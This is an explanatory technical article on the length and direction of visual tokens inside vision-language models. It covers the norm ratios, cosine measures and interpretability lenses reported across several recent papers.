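# Norms and directions of visual tokens inside language models

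## How an image enters a language model, and how its distance from text is measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Many open vision-language models began as ordinary language models, which work on vectors (lists of numbers). A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector is called the token's text embedding. An image has no entries in the table, so developers add components that turn the image into a few hundred vectors of the same size and put them into the sequence as if they were text embeddings. Each of these vectors is called a visual token and represents one patch or region of the image.

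Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured four open models and found that the norms of visual tokens were on average about 6 to 66 times those of text embeddings. Visual tokens also point in different directions from text embeddings. This separation is usually called the modality gap. The models still describe pictures and answer questions about them, often well, so it is unclear whether the gap does any harm or what would count as closing it.

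### One image, step by step

LLaVA is the standard example. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined CLIP, whose image half had learned from pairs of images and captions, to Vicuna, a chat model that handled only text. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, within months.

LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP's image network, the vision encoder, divides each image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder's layers exchange information between patches, so each output vector describes one patch in the context of the others. These vectors have 1,024 entries, so they don't yet match the size of the text embeddings in Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter version, which have 4,096.

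Matching them is the job of the connector. In the original LLaVA the connector is a single matrix W, and the visual tokens are simply W times the encoder's vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small network instead, two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. As *Imp* (2024) lays out in its account of LLaVA-1.5, the model then joins the results to the word embeddings of the user's instruction. In the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, the language model's input is

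$$[\,p_1, \ldots, p_{576},\; e_1, \ldots, e_T\,]$$

where each p is a visual token and each e a text embedding. From this point on the language model applies the same weights at every position, whether the vector there came from a pixel grid or from the table.

Other models vary the steps. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches down to 256 vectors before applying a linear map, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). But *Vision Inference Former* (2026) still describes encoder, connector and language model as the prevalent design.

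A text embedding is always one of a fixed set of vectors (32,000 in Vicuna), whereas a visual token can lie anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space. With a purely linear connector, doubling the norm of an encoder output doubles the norm of the visual token.

### What the training loss asks for

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first they used 595,000 image-caption pairs, kept the encoder and the language model frozen, and adjusted only the connector. In the second they adjusted the language model as well, on conversations and questions about images. (LLaVA-1.5 keeps this scheme, with 558,000 and 665,000 samples.) Both stages use the loss that trains language models in general, next-token prediction. For a caption with tokens y it reads

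$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \text{image})$$

where the sum runs over the caption's tokens only. Suppose the caption is "a dog on a beach". After "a", the loss is low if the model gives "dog" a high probability, and it is high otherwise. The image occurs only to the right of the bar, as something the prediction depends on. The model never has to predict a visual token, and no term compares a visual token with the embedding of "dog", or of any other word, in length or in direction.

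The first stage's loss measures only how well the model predicts the caption. Image features may become "aligned with the pre-trained LLM word embedding", as Liu and colleagues write, but only as a by-product. A visual token could be forty times longer than a word embedding and orthogonal to every noun's embedding without raising the loss, if the model still predicted the caption correctly. CLIP's training did reward agreement between image and caption vectors, but the caption vectors came from CLIP's own text network and didn't involve Vicuna's embedding table.

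### The residual stream and pre-norm

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream, which at each position is the running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For a visual token, the original embedding is the connector's output. Because layers add to the sum rather than replace it, a long connector output stays in the sum at full length unless a later layer adds its negative.

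Most current language models are also pre-norm. Each sublayer F works on a normalized copy of the hidden state h (the vector that a position carries at that depth) and adds its output to the unnormalized original:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)}))$$

A full layer does this twice, first with attention, which moves information between positions, and then with a feed-forward network, which treats each position separately (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*). The model normalizes once more before the prediction. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalized after the addition, Norm(h + F(h)). In such a model, the first normalization would remove any difference in length, except for what a learned gain puts back.

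Xiong and colleagues favoured pre-norm because its gradients are steadier early in training, which let them drop the usual slow warm-up. But pre-norm does not reset the length of the sum, and *Peri-LN* (2025) describes how hidden states can grow from layer to layer, in bad cases exponentially.

The normalization itself is usually RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. For a vector x with n entries, current models compute

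$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

Here g is a learned gain with one number per entry, the circled dot means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without ε, which the original formula omits, the length of x has no effect on the output. Multiplying x by 40 also multiplies the root mean square in the denominator by 40, so the two factors cancel. Before the gain is applied, every output lies on a sphere of radius √n, which is 64 for n = 4,096.

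With ε, normalization still nearly cancels the input's length. An input of length 1 has a mean square of 1/4,096, or about 0.000244. When ε = 10⁻⁶, a common setting, its output before the gain has length 63.87. Scaling the input to length 40 raises the output length to 64.00, a change of 0.2 percent, and leaves the direction unchanged. At ε = 10⁻⁵, also common, the shorter input's output is about 2 percent shorter than the longer input's.

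LayerNorm behaves the same way in this respect. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g + \beta$$

with μ and σ² the mean and variance of the entries of x and β a learned bias. *Layer Normalization* (2016) already pointed out that rescaling a single input leaves the result unchanged. The difference from RMSNorm is the subtraction of the mean, which makes LayerNorm indifferent to a constant added to every entry as well.

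A sublayer's output does not depend directly on the length of a visual token's vector. Multiplying every visual token by 40 at the input would barely change the information that the first attention sublayer passes to each text position. Length does matter when the sublayer's output is added to the token's vector, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

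### Length and direction as separate questions

Rescaling two vectors can greatly change the distance between them without changing their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if a visual token has length 40, about the mean that Li and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5, and a text embedding at right angles to it has length 1, the distance between them is √1601, or about 40.01, by Pythagoras. Rescaling both to length 1 reduces the distance to √2, or about 1.41, but their cosine similarity remains 0 because their directions haven't changed.

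The distance between the long vector and the short one is 39 when they point the same way and 41 when they point in opposite directions. Direction can therefore change the distance by at most 2 out of about 40, so the raw distance between a very long vector and a very short one in practice measures the long one's length.

The length, or norm, of a token's vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it contains no information about direction. Li and colleagues give a standard deviation of 45.58 around that mean of 39.96. Lengths can't be negative, so there must be a tail of very long tokens. For example, if 566 of an image's 576 tokens had length 25 and the other ten had length 900, the mean would be about 40 and the median 25. The median describes a typical patch better, but the few very long tokens that raise the mean may also matter. A paper that gives only one of the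 two doesn't show the shape of the distribution.

Cosine similarity has the opposite limitation, since it discards length. A near-zero cosine between images and text also means little without the cosines within each group for comparison. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero some 95 percent of the time. Words are nearly orthogonal to one another too. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) gives an average cosine of 0.04 between language tokens. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, summarize earlier work as finding that visual features start out nearly orthogonal to the text embedding space, but that alone is weak evidence of a large separation. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares cosines within and between the groups for 16 combinations of model and dataset, and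 finds averages of 0.325 within images, 0.101 within captions and 0.020 across the two. The contrast between these three averages is better evidence of a gap than the 0.020 alone.

When authors say that a group of vectors occupies a narrow cone, they mean that the cosines between those vectors are high. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* reports an average cosine of 0.38 among projected visual tokens. The square root of this average, 0.62, is roughly the mean cosine between a vector and the group's shared direction, which corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees from the cone's axis. The same calculation gives 79 degrees for language tokens. An angle of 52 degrees is not narrow by everyday standards, but it indicates a strong shared direction in a space where unrelated vectors are 90 degrees apart. A cone describes the spread of one group, not where the other group lies. Some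 of the similarity among visual tokens may also come from the images themselves, since patches of the same blue sky should resemble one another.

Cones often appear in plots. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), for example, projects image and text states onto three principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Such a plot shows only three of thousands of dimensions, so two clouds of points that overlap in it may still be far apart in another.

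Visual and text vectors are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them. To check this, one trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* reports a probe accuracy of 0.999, against 0.491 when the labels are shuffled, which rules out the concern that a classifier with thousands of inputs could fit any labels. But a small constant offset in one coordinate is enough for a perfect score, so the score doesn't show how far apart the two groups are, or whether the boundary relies on differences in length or direction.

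The remaining measures compare the two groups as wholes. The simplest is the distance between their averages, or centroids. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) normalizes this distance by the variance within each modality, because the raw number depends on the scale of the vectors, which differs between architectures. The Fréchet distance (FID), borrowed from the evaluation of image generators, also takes in how each group spreads around its centroid, but no other feature of its shape. *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (2024) computes it at every layer and aggregates the results into one score. It first rescales visual and text vectors by a common factor, which makes layers comparable and keeps the ratio of the two lengths, and removes outliers. If the outliers are the rare tokens with very large norms, the score leaves out the tokens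 that raise the mean norm. Because the score combines length, direction and spread, a change in any of the three could lower it.

Several of these measures can at once miss a large gap that comparing norms would reveal. If visual tokens were scattered evenly over a sphere of radius 40 around the origin, and text embeddings over a sphere of radius 1 with the same center, every visual token would be at least 39 units from every text embedding. But the centroids would coincide, the average cosine between the groups would be zero, neither group would form a cone, and no flat boundary would separate them cleanly.

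### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Papers on the modality gap often suggest that visual tokens are "out of distribution" for the language model, meaning unlike its usual inputs. Whether they are depends on what they are compared with, and researchers use at least three reference points.

One reference for measuring a visual token's distance from text is the text embedding table. The table is a finite set of points, and a connector's output will almost never match one exactly, so it is more useful to check whether a visual token's nearest word makes sense. *EmbedLens*, the method of *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), computes the cosine between a visual token and every row of the table and lists the best matches. Cosine ignores length, so a token can pass this test even if its norm is far too large.

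Visual tokens can also be compared with the hidden states that text produces in later layers. After some layers, the hidden state of a word in a sentence, called its contextual text representation, no longer looks much like the word's entry in the embedding table, and a visual token might resemble that later state instead. To test this, Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million captions through each language model, stored the states of every token at eight layers, and searched them for each visual token's nearest neighbours. Hidden states can also grow with depth, so a norm that no row of the table has could be ordinary for a word after fifteen layers. A claim that visual tokens have unusual norms is therefore incomplete without the layer it refers to.

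The last is what the model can process, which shows in its output. Frozen language models give the cleanest test, since their weights have never adapted to images. Krojer and colleagues paired three vision encoders with three language models and trained only the connectors. Another AI model scored the captions from the nine resulting models at an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf vision-language model. The gap has many possible causes. One is DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, whose captions averaged only 4.4. Still, language models trained only on text could clearly make some use of these vectors.

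Once a second training stage has changed the language model's weights, as in LLaVA, visual tokens are by definition part of the model's training distribution, wherever they lie relative to word embeddings. Conversely, if the embedding of "banana" replaced the token for a patch that shows a dog, it would match a row of the embedding table exactly and have a normal length, but it would misrepresent the patch.

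## Measured lengths of visual tokens at the input

Li and colleagues published the most complete comparison of norms at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They ran 1,000 samples from three visual question-answering benchmarks (MMBench, POPE and MM-Star) through vision encoders and full models, then averaged the norms of the output vectors. For text, they averaged the norms of the rows in each language model's embedding table, which requires no samples.

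The encoder outputs had mean norms of 29.3 for CLIP, 59.4 for SigLIP2, 71.8 for SigLIP and 72.2 for MoonViT. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are Google's counterparts to CLIP, and MoonViT is the encoder of the Kimi-VL model. Text embeddings had mean norms of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B, 1.09 in Llama-3.2-3B and 1.38 in Qwen3-8B. The encoder outputs are therefore about 21 to 90 times as long as the text embeddings, depending on the pairing.

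Norms grow with the number of entries, and the encoder vectors have 1,024 or 1,152 entries while those in the text tables have 3,072 to 4,096. The ratio between them is therefore larger per entry than it is for the norms. The root mean square entry is about 0.9 for CLIP and 2.1 for SigLIP, but 0.013 to 0.022 for the three text tables.

### Before and after the connector

The connector transforms these vectors before the language model receives them. Li and colleagues measured the norms on both sides of the connector in four open models. The ratios in the last two columns are their mean visual norm divided by the mean text norm.

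| Model | Before connector (mean ± s.d.) | After connector (mean ± s.d.) | Text embedding | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.71 ± 16.87 | 39.96 ± 45.58 | 1.08 | 27 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484.24 ± 3,882.82 | 56.88 ± 25.73 | 0.86 | 4,051 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 137.93 ± 34.43 | 4.78 ± 2.21 | 0.85 | 162 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.44 ± 4.58 | 4.58 ± 2.03 | 0.80 | 59 | 5.7 |

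Three of the connectors shorten the vectors, by a factor of 61 in Qwen2.5-VL, 29 in Kimi-VL and 10 in GLM-4.1V. LLaVA-1.5's connector lengthens them by a factor of 1.4. That increase comes entirely from the larger number of entries, since the typical entry shrinks from 0.90 to 0.62.

Qwen2.5-VL's connector shortens visual tokens the most but still leaves the largest ratio. The connectors of Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V all contain a normalization layer, yet the three models' final norms differ by a factor of 12. Li and colleagues conclude that a normalization layer inside the connector does not guarantee matching norms. A linear map after the normalization can still give its output any length. Li and colleagues also note that the models' technical reports seldom discuss the matter.

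We cannot tell from the table which design choice produces a short visual token, because the four models differ in encoder, connector, language model and training data all at once, and there is only one version of each model.

### Norms in newer models

As part of one experiment, *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) lists a text norm and an image norm at the language model's input for ten models, including Qwen3-VL and several other recent open models. The paper studies massive activations, which are enormous values that a few tokens acquire in one or two entries as they pass through a language model. The ratios are again simple divisions of these norms, and they are approximate because the paper rounds the text norms to one decimal.

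| Model | Underlying language model | Text norm | Visual norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 19.9 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 39.4 | 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 1.4 | 19.0 | 14 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 1.4 | 23.8 | 17 |
| Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-8B | 1.5 | 85.2 | 57 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 38.5 | 30 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-32B | 1.3 | 57.6 | 44 |
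| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-32B | 1.1 | 88.5 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.3 | 158.2 | 122 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.5 | 16.7 | 33 |

So the gap persists in newer models. All ten have visual tokens at least 14 times as long as their text embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues found ratios below 6 in Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. But models with low ratios could be missing from the table, because Ngnawé and colleagues studied 25 models and listed norms only for those in which visual tokens develop massive activations. The fifteen they left out include LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the base version of GLM-4.1V. The paper also gives no standard deviations for these norms.

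Model size does not reliably predict the norm of visual tokens. In the InternVL3.5 family the norm rises steadily with model size, but in Qwen3-VL it falls by half from 4B to 8B and then more than quadruples at 32B. The norm also varies among models built on the same language model. Three of the models use Qwen3-8B, and their visual norms are 19.0, 23.8 and 85.2.

*MiX* (2026), a paper on hardware for running vision-language models at low numerical precision, independently profiled the older Qwen2-VL-7B on one image, a rendered invoice. The mean magnitude of an entry was 0.312 for visual tokens and 0.0091 for text, a ratio of about 34. A vector's norm is at least the mean magnitude of its entries times the square root of their number, so with 3,584 entries the visual tokens had an average norm of at least 18.7. For text the same bound is 0.54, which is compatible with the 0.68 that Li and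 colleagues give for that model's embedding table. One image isn't enough to establish an average for the model, but the figure is well within the range of the others.

### The spread, and the longest tokens

In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation of the token lengths is 59 percent of the mean before the connector but exceeds the mean after it, so the connector makes the lengths larger and less even. In the other three models, the standard deviation after the connector is about 45 percent of the mean. A ratio of means therefore describes a typical token fairly well in those three models but rather poorly in LLaVA-1.5.

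In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted the full distribution of token norms for 5,000 image-text pairs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They measured each token after the connector, apparently in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they used in their other tests. Visual norms ranged from about 10 to about 1,000. Text norms ranged from about 0.3 to 1, with a mean of 0.83 and a maximum of 1.22. Even the shortest visual tokens were several times as long as the longest text embedding.

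Tokens of length 1,000 must be rare if the mean and standard deviation from Li and colleagues also hold for these images. A token that long lies 960 above the mean, so its squared deviation is about 920,000. The average squared deviation over all tokens is 45.58², or about 2,080. Therefore, at most one token in 440 can be that long, which is one or two per image of 576 tokens. The same reasoning allows at most five or six tokens of length 500 or more per image.

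Krojer and colleagues found much longer visual tokens in nine models, which pair each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with each of three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B). In all nine, visual tokens were longer than text tokens, often by one or two orders of magnitude. DINOv2 produced the longest visual tokens with every language model. This may be because it was trained without text, but we can't tell from only one such encoder.

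These comparisons pool the input with the later layers, so the extreme values may not come from the input. With LLaMA3, the longest visual token occurs at the input, but with OLMo and Qwen2 it occurs at layer 24, after the language model has added to it many times.

Krojer and colleagues plotted a histogram of the 3,584 or 4,096 entries in each model's longest visual token. All nine histograms looked roughly Gaussian. In a Gaussian vector of that size, the largest entry is typically a bit under four standard deviations and accounts for less than half a percent of the squared length. These tokens are long because their entries are generally large. By contrast, in an example of massive activation that Ngnawé and colleagues plot from deep inside Qwen3-VL-8B, one entry reaches 7,008, while the next largest is 436 and the median is 4.6.

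The effect of normalization on a long token depends on how the token's entries are distributed. A Gaussian token keeps its pattern of entries, however long it is. But if one entry dominated the length, dividing by that length would leave all the others close to zero in the sublayer's input.

The evidence for the Gaussian shape is thin, however, because it consists of one token per model, and only the three LLaMA3 tokens come from the input. Long tokens at the input probably don't all have the same shape, since some models also have visual tokens that enter the language model with a value of 100 or more already in one of the entries prone to massive activations. Ngnawé and colleagues follow earlier work in attributing these to the vision encoder, and leave them out of their counts.

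The entries in the histograms had standard deviations of about 10 to 20 for OLMo and about 1,700 to 11,000 for the other two language models. Multiplying by 64, the square root of 4,096, gives norms of roughly 640 to 1,300 for OLMo's longest tokens and more than 100,000 for LLaMA3's. Krojer and colleagues infer that the connector, or possibly the encoder before it, produces tokens at a different scale for each target language model. The same three frozen encoders were used with every language model, so the difference should come from the connectors.

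For OLMo and LLaMA3, this inference holds even though the measurements mix layers. OLMo's visual tokens stay near or below 1,000 at every layer, including the input, while LLaMA3's longest tokens exceed 100,000 at the input itself. The inference doesn't follow for Qwen2, because its longest tokens come from layer 24 and could have been much shorter at the input. The three models built on Qwen3-8B show that the target language model is only one of several influences on token length, at least when developers also change the encoder, the data and the language model's weights.

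### Where the length comes from

Part of the length may come from the vision encoder. Most modern encoders are also pre-norm transformers, and Li and colleagues argue that their outputs are long because the residual stream grows with each layer. If each of 24 layers adds a vector of length c, the sum has a length of about 4.9c (√24 × c) when the directions are unrelated and 24c when they are all the same. Qwen2.5-VL's output length of 3,484 looks like the result of such growth.

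But this growth explains the length at the language model's input only if no later step removes it. A normalization at the end of the encoder or the start of the connector would remove it, and the length would then depend on its gain and the maps that follow. Qwen2.5-VL's drop from 3,484 to 57 shows that the encoder's scale may have little effect on the final one.

If a connector happens to produce vectors of length 40 during training, neither the training loss nor the pre-norm language model directly pushes it to shrink them. However, a trained model may not work as well if the scale is then changed. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* finds that multiplying the visual tokens by 0.01 at the input degrades visual understanding.

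Normalization layers can also make visual tokens long. If the learned gain is 1, its usual starting value, an output with n entries has length √n, which is 32 for 1,024 entries, 45 for 2,048 and 64 for 4,096. To match a text embedding of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the gain would have to be about 1/64, or 0.016.

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity whose connector ends in a LayerNorm. Its developers added the layer to bring visual tokens to a scale comparable to that of text embeddings. At the model's width of 2,048, a LayerNorm with a gain of 1 would give visual tokens a length of about 45. If the model's text embeddings are about as long as those of other models, the layer would keep visual tokens roughly 45 times as long as text embeddings.

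Training could lower the gain, but it fell only slightly when Li and colleagues added a LayerNorm after a LLaVA-style connector. The average gain started at the default of 1 and was 0.96 at the end of the first training stage. Given that average, the gain vector's norm of 53.25 implies a width of 3,072 and visual tokens with a norm of about 53.

The sizes of the vectors' entries may explain why so many ratios are in the tens. After the connector, visual and text vectors have the same number of entries, so the ratio of their norms equals the ratio of their typical entries. Neural networks usually keep the values that pass between their layers near 1. Embedding tables often start from random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the three tables that Li and colleagues measured are still close to that, at 0.013 to 0.022. Typical entries of 1 and 0.02 would give a ratio of 50, regardless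 of the vectors' width.

The typical visual entry is 0.30 in Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.62 in LLaVA-1.5, 0.95 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.3 in Molmo2-8B, so 1 is only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate. In GLM-4.1V, the typical entry is only 0.07 if the model's width is 4,096. Still, a ratio of 30 or 60 doesn't need an explanation specific to images, because two components that scale their numbers differently would produce it.

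### Ovis 2.5 as a test

Ovis 2.5 allows a more exact check. According to the *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025), the model has a table of "visual words" that mirrors its table of text embeddings. For each patch, a network outputs a probability for every visual word, and the patch's visual token is the average of the table's rows, weighted by these probabilities.

Li and colleagues report that the rows of this table have a norm of 64.00 ± 0.71, against 1.38 ± 0.32 for the text table, a ratio of 46. They suggest that the length comes from the SigLIP2 encoder. The number 64 is also the square root of 4,096, which is almost certainly the width of the rows. The code that runs Ovis 2.5 in vLLM, a widely used software library, sets the width of the visual table to the hidden size of the language model (*ovis2 5*). The text norm of 1.38 is exactly what Li and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, which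 has 4,096 entries per vector.

The published lengths match those of random rows. If each row consisted of 4,096 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, its squared length would have a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90.5. Taking the square root divides that spread by twice the length, 128, which gives 0.707. Random rows would therefore measure 64.00 ± 0.71, which matches the published figure to the last digit. A normalization layer with a gain of 1 would also give a length of 64, but with a standard deviation of practically zero.

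The rows probably still have the lengths of their random initialization, since PyTorch, the most common library for building such models, initializes embedding tables from a standard normal distribution by default. SigLIP2's outputs, with 1,152 entries and norms of 59.37 ± 106.08, don't fit that distribution nearly as well. Training may have changed the rows' directions somewhat with little effect on their lengths. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a row of length 64 gives a row of length 64.2. The initialization code would confirm or rule out this explanation, but it is hard to explain otherwise why both the mean and the standard deviation match.

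The model's visual tokens can be shorter than the rows of the table, because each token is a weighted average of rows, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If a patch gives all its probability to one visual word, its token has length 64. If it spreads the probability evenly over k words whose rows are nearly orthogonal, as random rows are, the length is 64/√k, which is 20 for ten words and 6.4 for a hundred. An even spread over about 2,150 words would bring the length down to the text norm of 1.38. So 64 is close to an upper limit, and how far below it the actual tokens lie depends on how concentrated the probabilities are.

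### What to compare a visual token with

All the ratios so far divide by the norm of a row in the embedding table, or of a text embedding taken from it. An average over the table gives a rare word fragment the same weight as a comma. In Qwen2.5-7B the comma has a norm of 1.10 and the average row 0.80, so the embeddings in real text may be somewhat longer than the table average. The difference seems to go the other way for LLaVA-1.5, where Li and colleagues report a norm of 1.08 for the table and Qi and colleagues report 0.83 for caption tokens.

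Multimodal training can also change the norms in the embedding table. Li and colleagues report that the average norm rose from 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.90 in its vision-language version (their connector table gives 0.86 for the latter, without explanation). They take the increase as a sign that the model compensates for its long visual tokens. But the average for Qwen2-VL fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.682, although its visual tokens are also long. The change is clearer for the two special tokens that mark the beginning and end of an image, whose norms in Qwen2-VL are 2.46 and 2.33, more than twice that of any other token. All these differences matter little when the ratio is 37 or 66.

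Some models, such as Google's Gemma, multiply each text embedding by the square root of the model's width before the first layer, as the original 2017 transformer did. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 has a width of 2,304, so the factor is 48. A row of length 1 in the embedding table therefore enters the first layer with length 48, which is longer than the average visual token in LLaVA-1.5. Comparing visual tokens with the unscaled table would show a large gap in length that is not present at the input to the first layer.

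For such a model, the ratio also depends on how the code treats the visual tokens. If the code puts them into the sequence before the multiplication, they grow by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. If it inserts them afterwards, or divides them by the factor beforehand, only the text vectors grow. It is safest to measure both kinds of vector where they enter the first layer. Neither table above includes a model based on Gemma. PaliGemma 2 is among the 25 models of Ngnawé and colleagues, but not among the ten with input norms.

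Text vectors also change length inside the model. When Ngnawé and colleagues fed single tokens to the language model of Qwen3-VL-4B, vectors that entered with a norm of 1.1 reached norms of 20 to 34 within the first six blocks. A token fed alone is in the first position of the sequence, which is unusual, so this may not hold for words in general. But by that measure, the same model's visual tokens, with a norm of 39.4 at the input, are only slightly longer than text a few layers in.

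## Measured directions of visual tokens at the input

Rescaling a visual token to the length of a word embedding does not change its direction. Researchers have measured direction in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. Visual tokens and text vectors are close to orthogonal when averaged over many pairs. But the text vectors nearest to a single visual token often correspond to words that describe the image.

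### Separate cones

Shukor and Cord (2024) made an early measurement in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*. They kept the language model Vicuna-v1.5-7B frozen and trained only connectors. In one setup, each connector learned a single task on images, video or audio. In the other, a variant of LLaVA-1.5, one connector learned several image tasks. After every block of the language model, they averaged each example's perceptual tokens into one vector and its text tokens into another, and compared the two.

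Average tokens from the same modality had high cosine similarity with one another. The cosine similarity between perceptual and text tokens was only about 0.1 in the single-task models and 0.15 in the LLaVA variant. Shukor and Cord concluded that the modalities occupy different narrow cones.

Averaging cancels what differs between tokens and keeps what they share, so it makes a cone look narrower than it is. Suppose all tokens have length 1 and two text tokens have an average cosine of 0.04, the value given earlier for language tokens. The averages of two 20-token captions then have a cosine of about 0.45. With 576 visual tokens per image and an average cosine of 0.38, the averages of two images would have a cosine above 0.99. On the same assumptions, a cosine of 0.1 between an image average and a caption average corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.02 between individual visual and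 text tokens.

Shukor and Cord report similar findings from token-by-token measures, so averaging probably doesn't create the separation. The narrowness is disputed, however. After many experiments of their own on such cones, Krojer and colleagues came to think earlier papers had oversimplified the effects. Their first author is no longer confident that different modalities occupy different narrow cones in a language model.

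In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) computed the median cosine similarity between image and text states at each layer, using 10,000 image-caption pairs from Flickr30k. The median stayed below 0.10 at every layer in the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Chameleon, but started at about 0.2 in Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision.

The description "nearly orthogonal" fits only Chameleon well. In LLaVA-OneVision, image and text states share a small but definite component from the first layers on. Their cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, but the states have 3,584 entries, and at that size 0.2 is twelve standard deviations above the average for random directions.

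Chameleon and Emu3 also differ from the models discussed so far in that they have no connector. A separate network converts the image into codes from a fixed list, and the model looks up a learned vector for each code, as it does for words. Both models were trained from scratch on images and text together. Near-orthogonality can therefore arise without a connector and without a language model first trained on text alone.

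Serra and colleagues also grouped the states into clusters. In LLaVA-OneVision's first layers, almost every cluster contained states from only one modality. The clustering method depends on norm as well as direction, so the large difference in norms could produce that result by itself.

An average cosine near zero is also weaker evidence than it seems. If v̄ and t̄ are the averages of N visual and M text vectors, each first rescaled to length 1, then

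$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\cos(v_i, t_j) = \bar v \cdot \bar t$$

The average over all pairs depends only on the two group averages, so it cannot show whether patches of dogs are closer to "dog" than to "cat". Testing this requires finding the text vectors nearest to individual visual tokens.

### Three ways to read a visual token

Krojer and colleagues compared three methods for matching visual tokens to words, which they call lenses. Each lens scores the vector at a visual token's position against every vector in a different reference set, then returns the words for the five highest-scoring vectors.

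EmbeddingLens uses the table of text embeddings and makes the same comparison as the EmbedLens method mentioned earlier, despite the slightly different name.

A language model uses its unembedding matrix to convert its last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. LogitLens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from any layer, so its result is closer to a prediction of the next word than to a description of the current one. For example, in an image that contained written text, LogitLens returned "potato" for a patch where LatentLens returned "couch".

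LatentLens, proposed by Krojer and colleagues, compares visual tokens with the collection of contextual text representations described earlier. The 2.99 million phrases used to build the collection come from Visual Genome, a dataset of short descriptions of image regions, and the eight layers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To limit storage, the researchers kept at most 20 states per vocabulary item and layer, which left about 2.5 million states. LatentLens scores matches by cosine similarity, as EmbeddingLens does. Because each state comes from a word in a phrase, the method can also return the phrase, such as "stone tower with gold clocks" for a match with "clocks".

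The three methods gave different outputs for one randomly chosen visual token at the input of the OLMo model with a SigLIP encoder. EmbeddingLens returned "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy". LogitLens returned "cir", "faucet" and "rawn". The best matches from LatentLens were "swirling", "swirls" and "frizzy", in phrases about a bear's paws, a plane's tail and a cat's tail.

The length of the visual token doesn't affect the order of its matches under any of the three lenses. LogitLens doesn't use the cosine, but doubling the length doubles every score, so the order stays the same.

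### How many tokens have a fitting description

The comparison covers 15 vision-language models. Nine pair each of the three encoders with each of the three frozen language models described earlier, and six are off-the-shelf models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each model and layer, Krojer and colleagues sampled 100 image patches and had GPT-5 judge the five words from each lens. They gave GPT-5 the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fitted.

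| Lens | Reference vectors | Score | Interpretable tokens, mean over models and layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Text embeddings | Cosine | 32% |
| LogitLens | Unembedding matrix | Inner product | 24% |
| LatentLens | Contextual text representations | Cosine | 68% |

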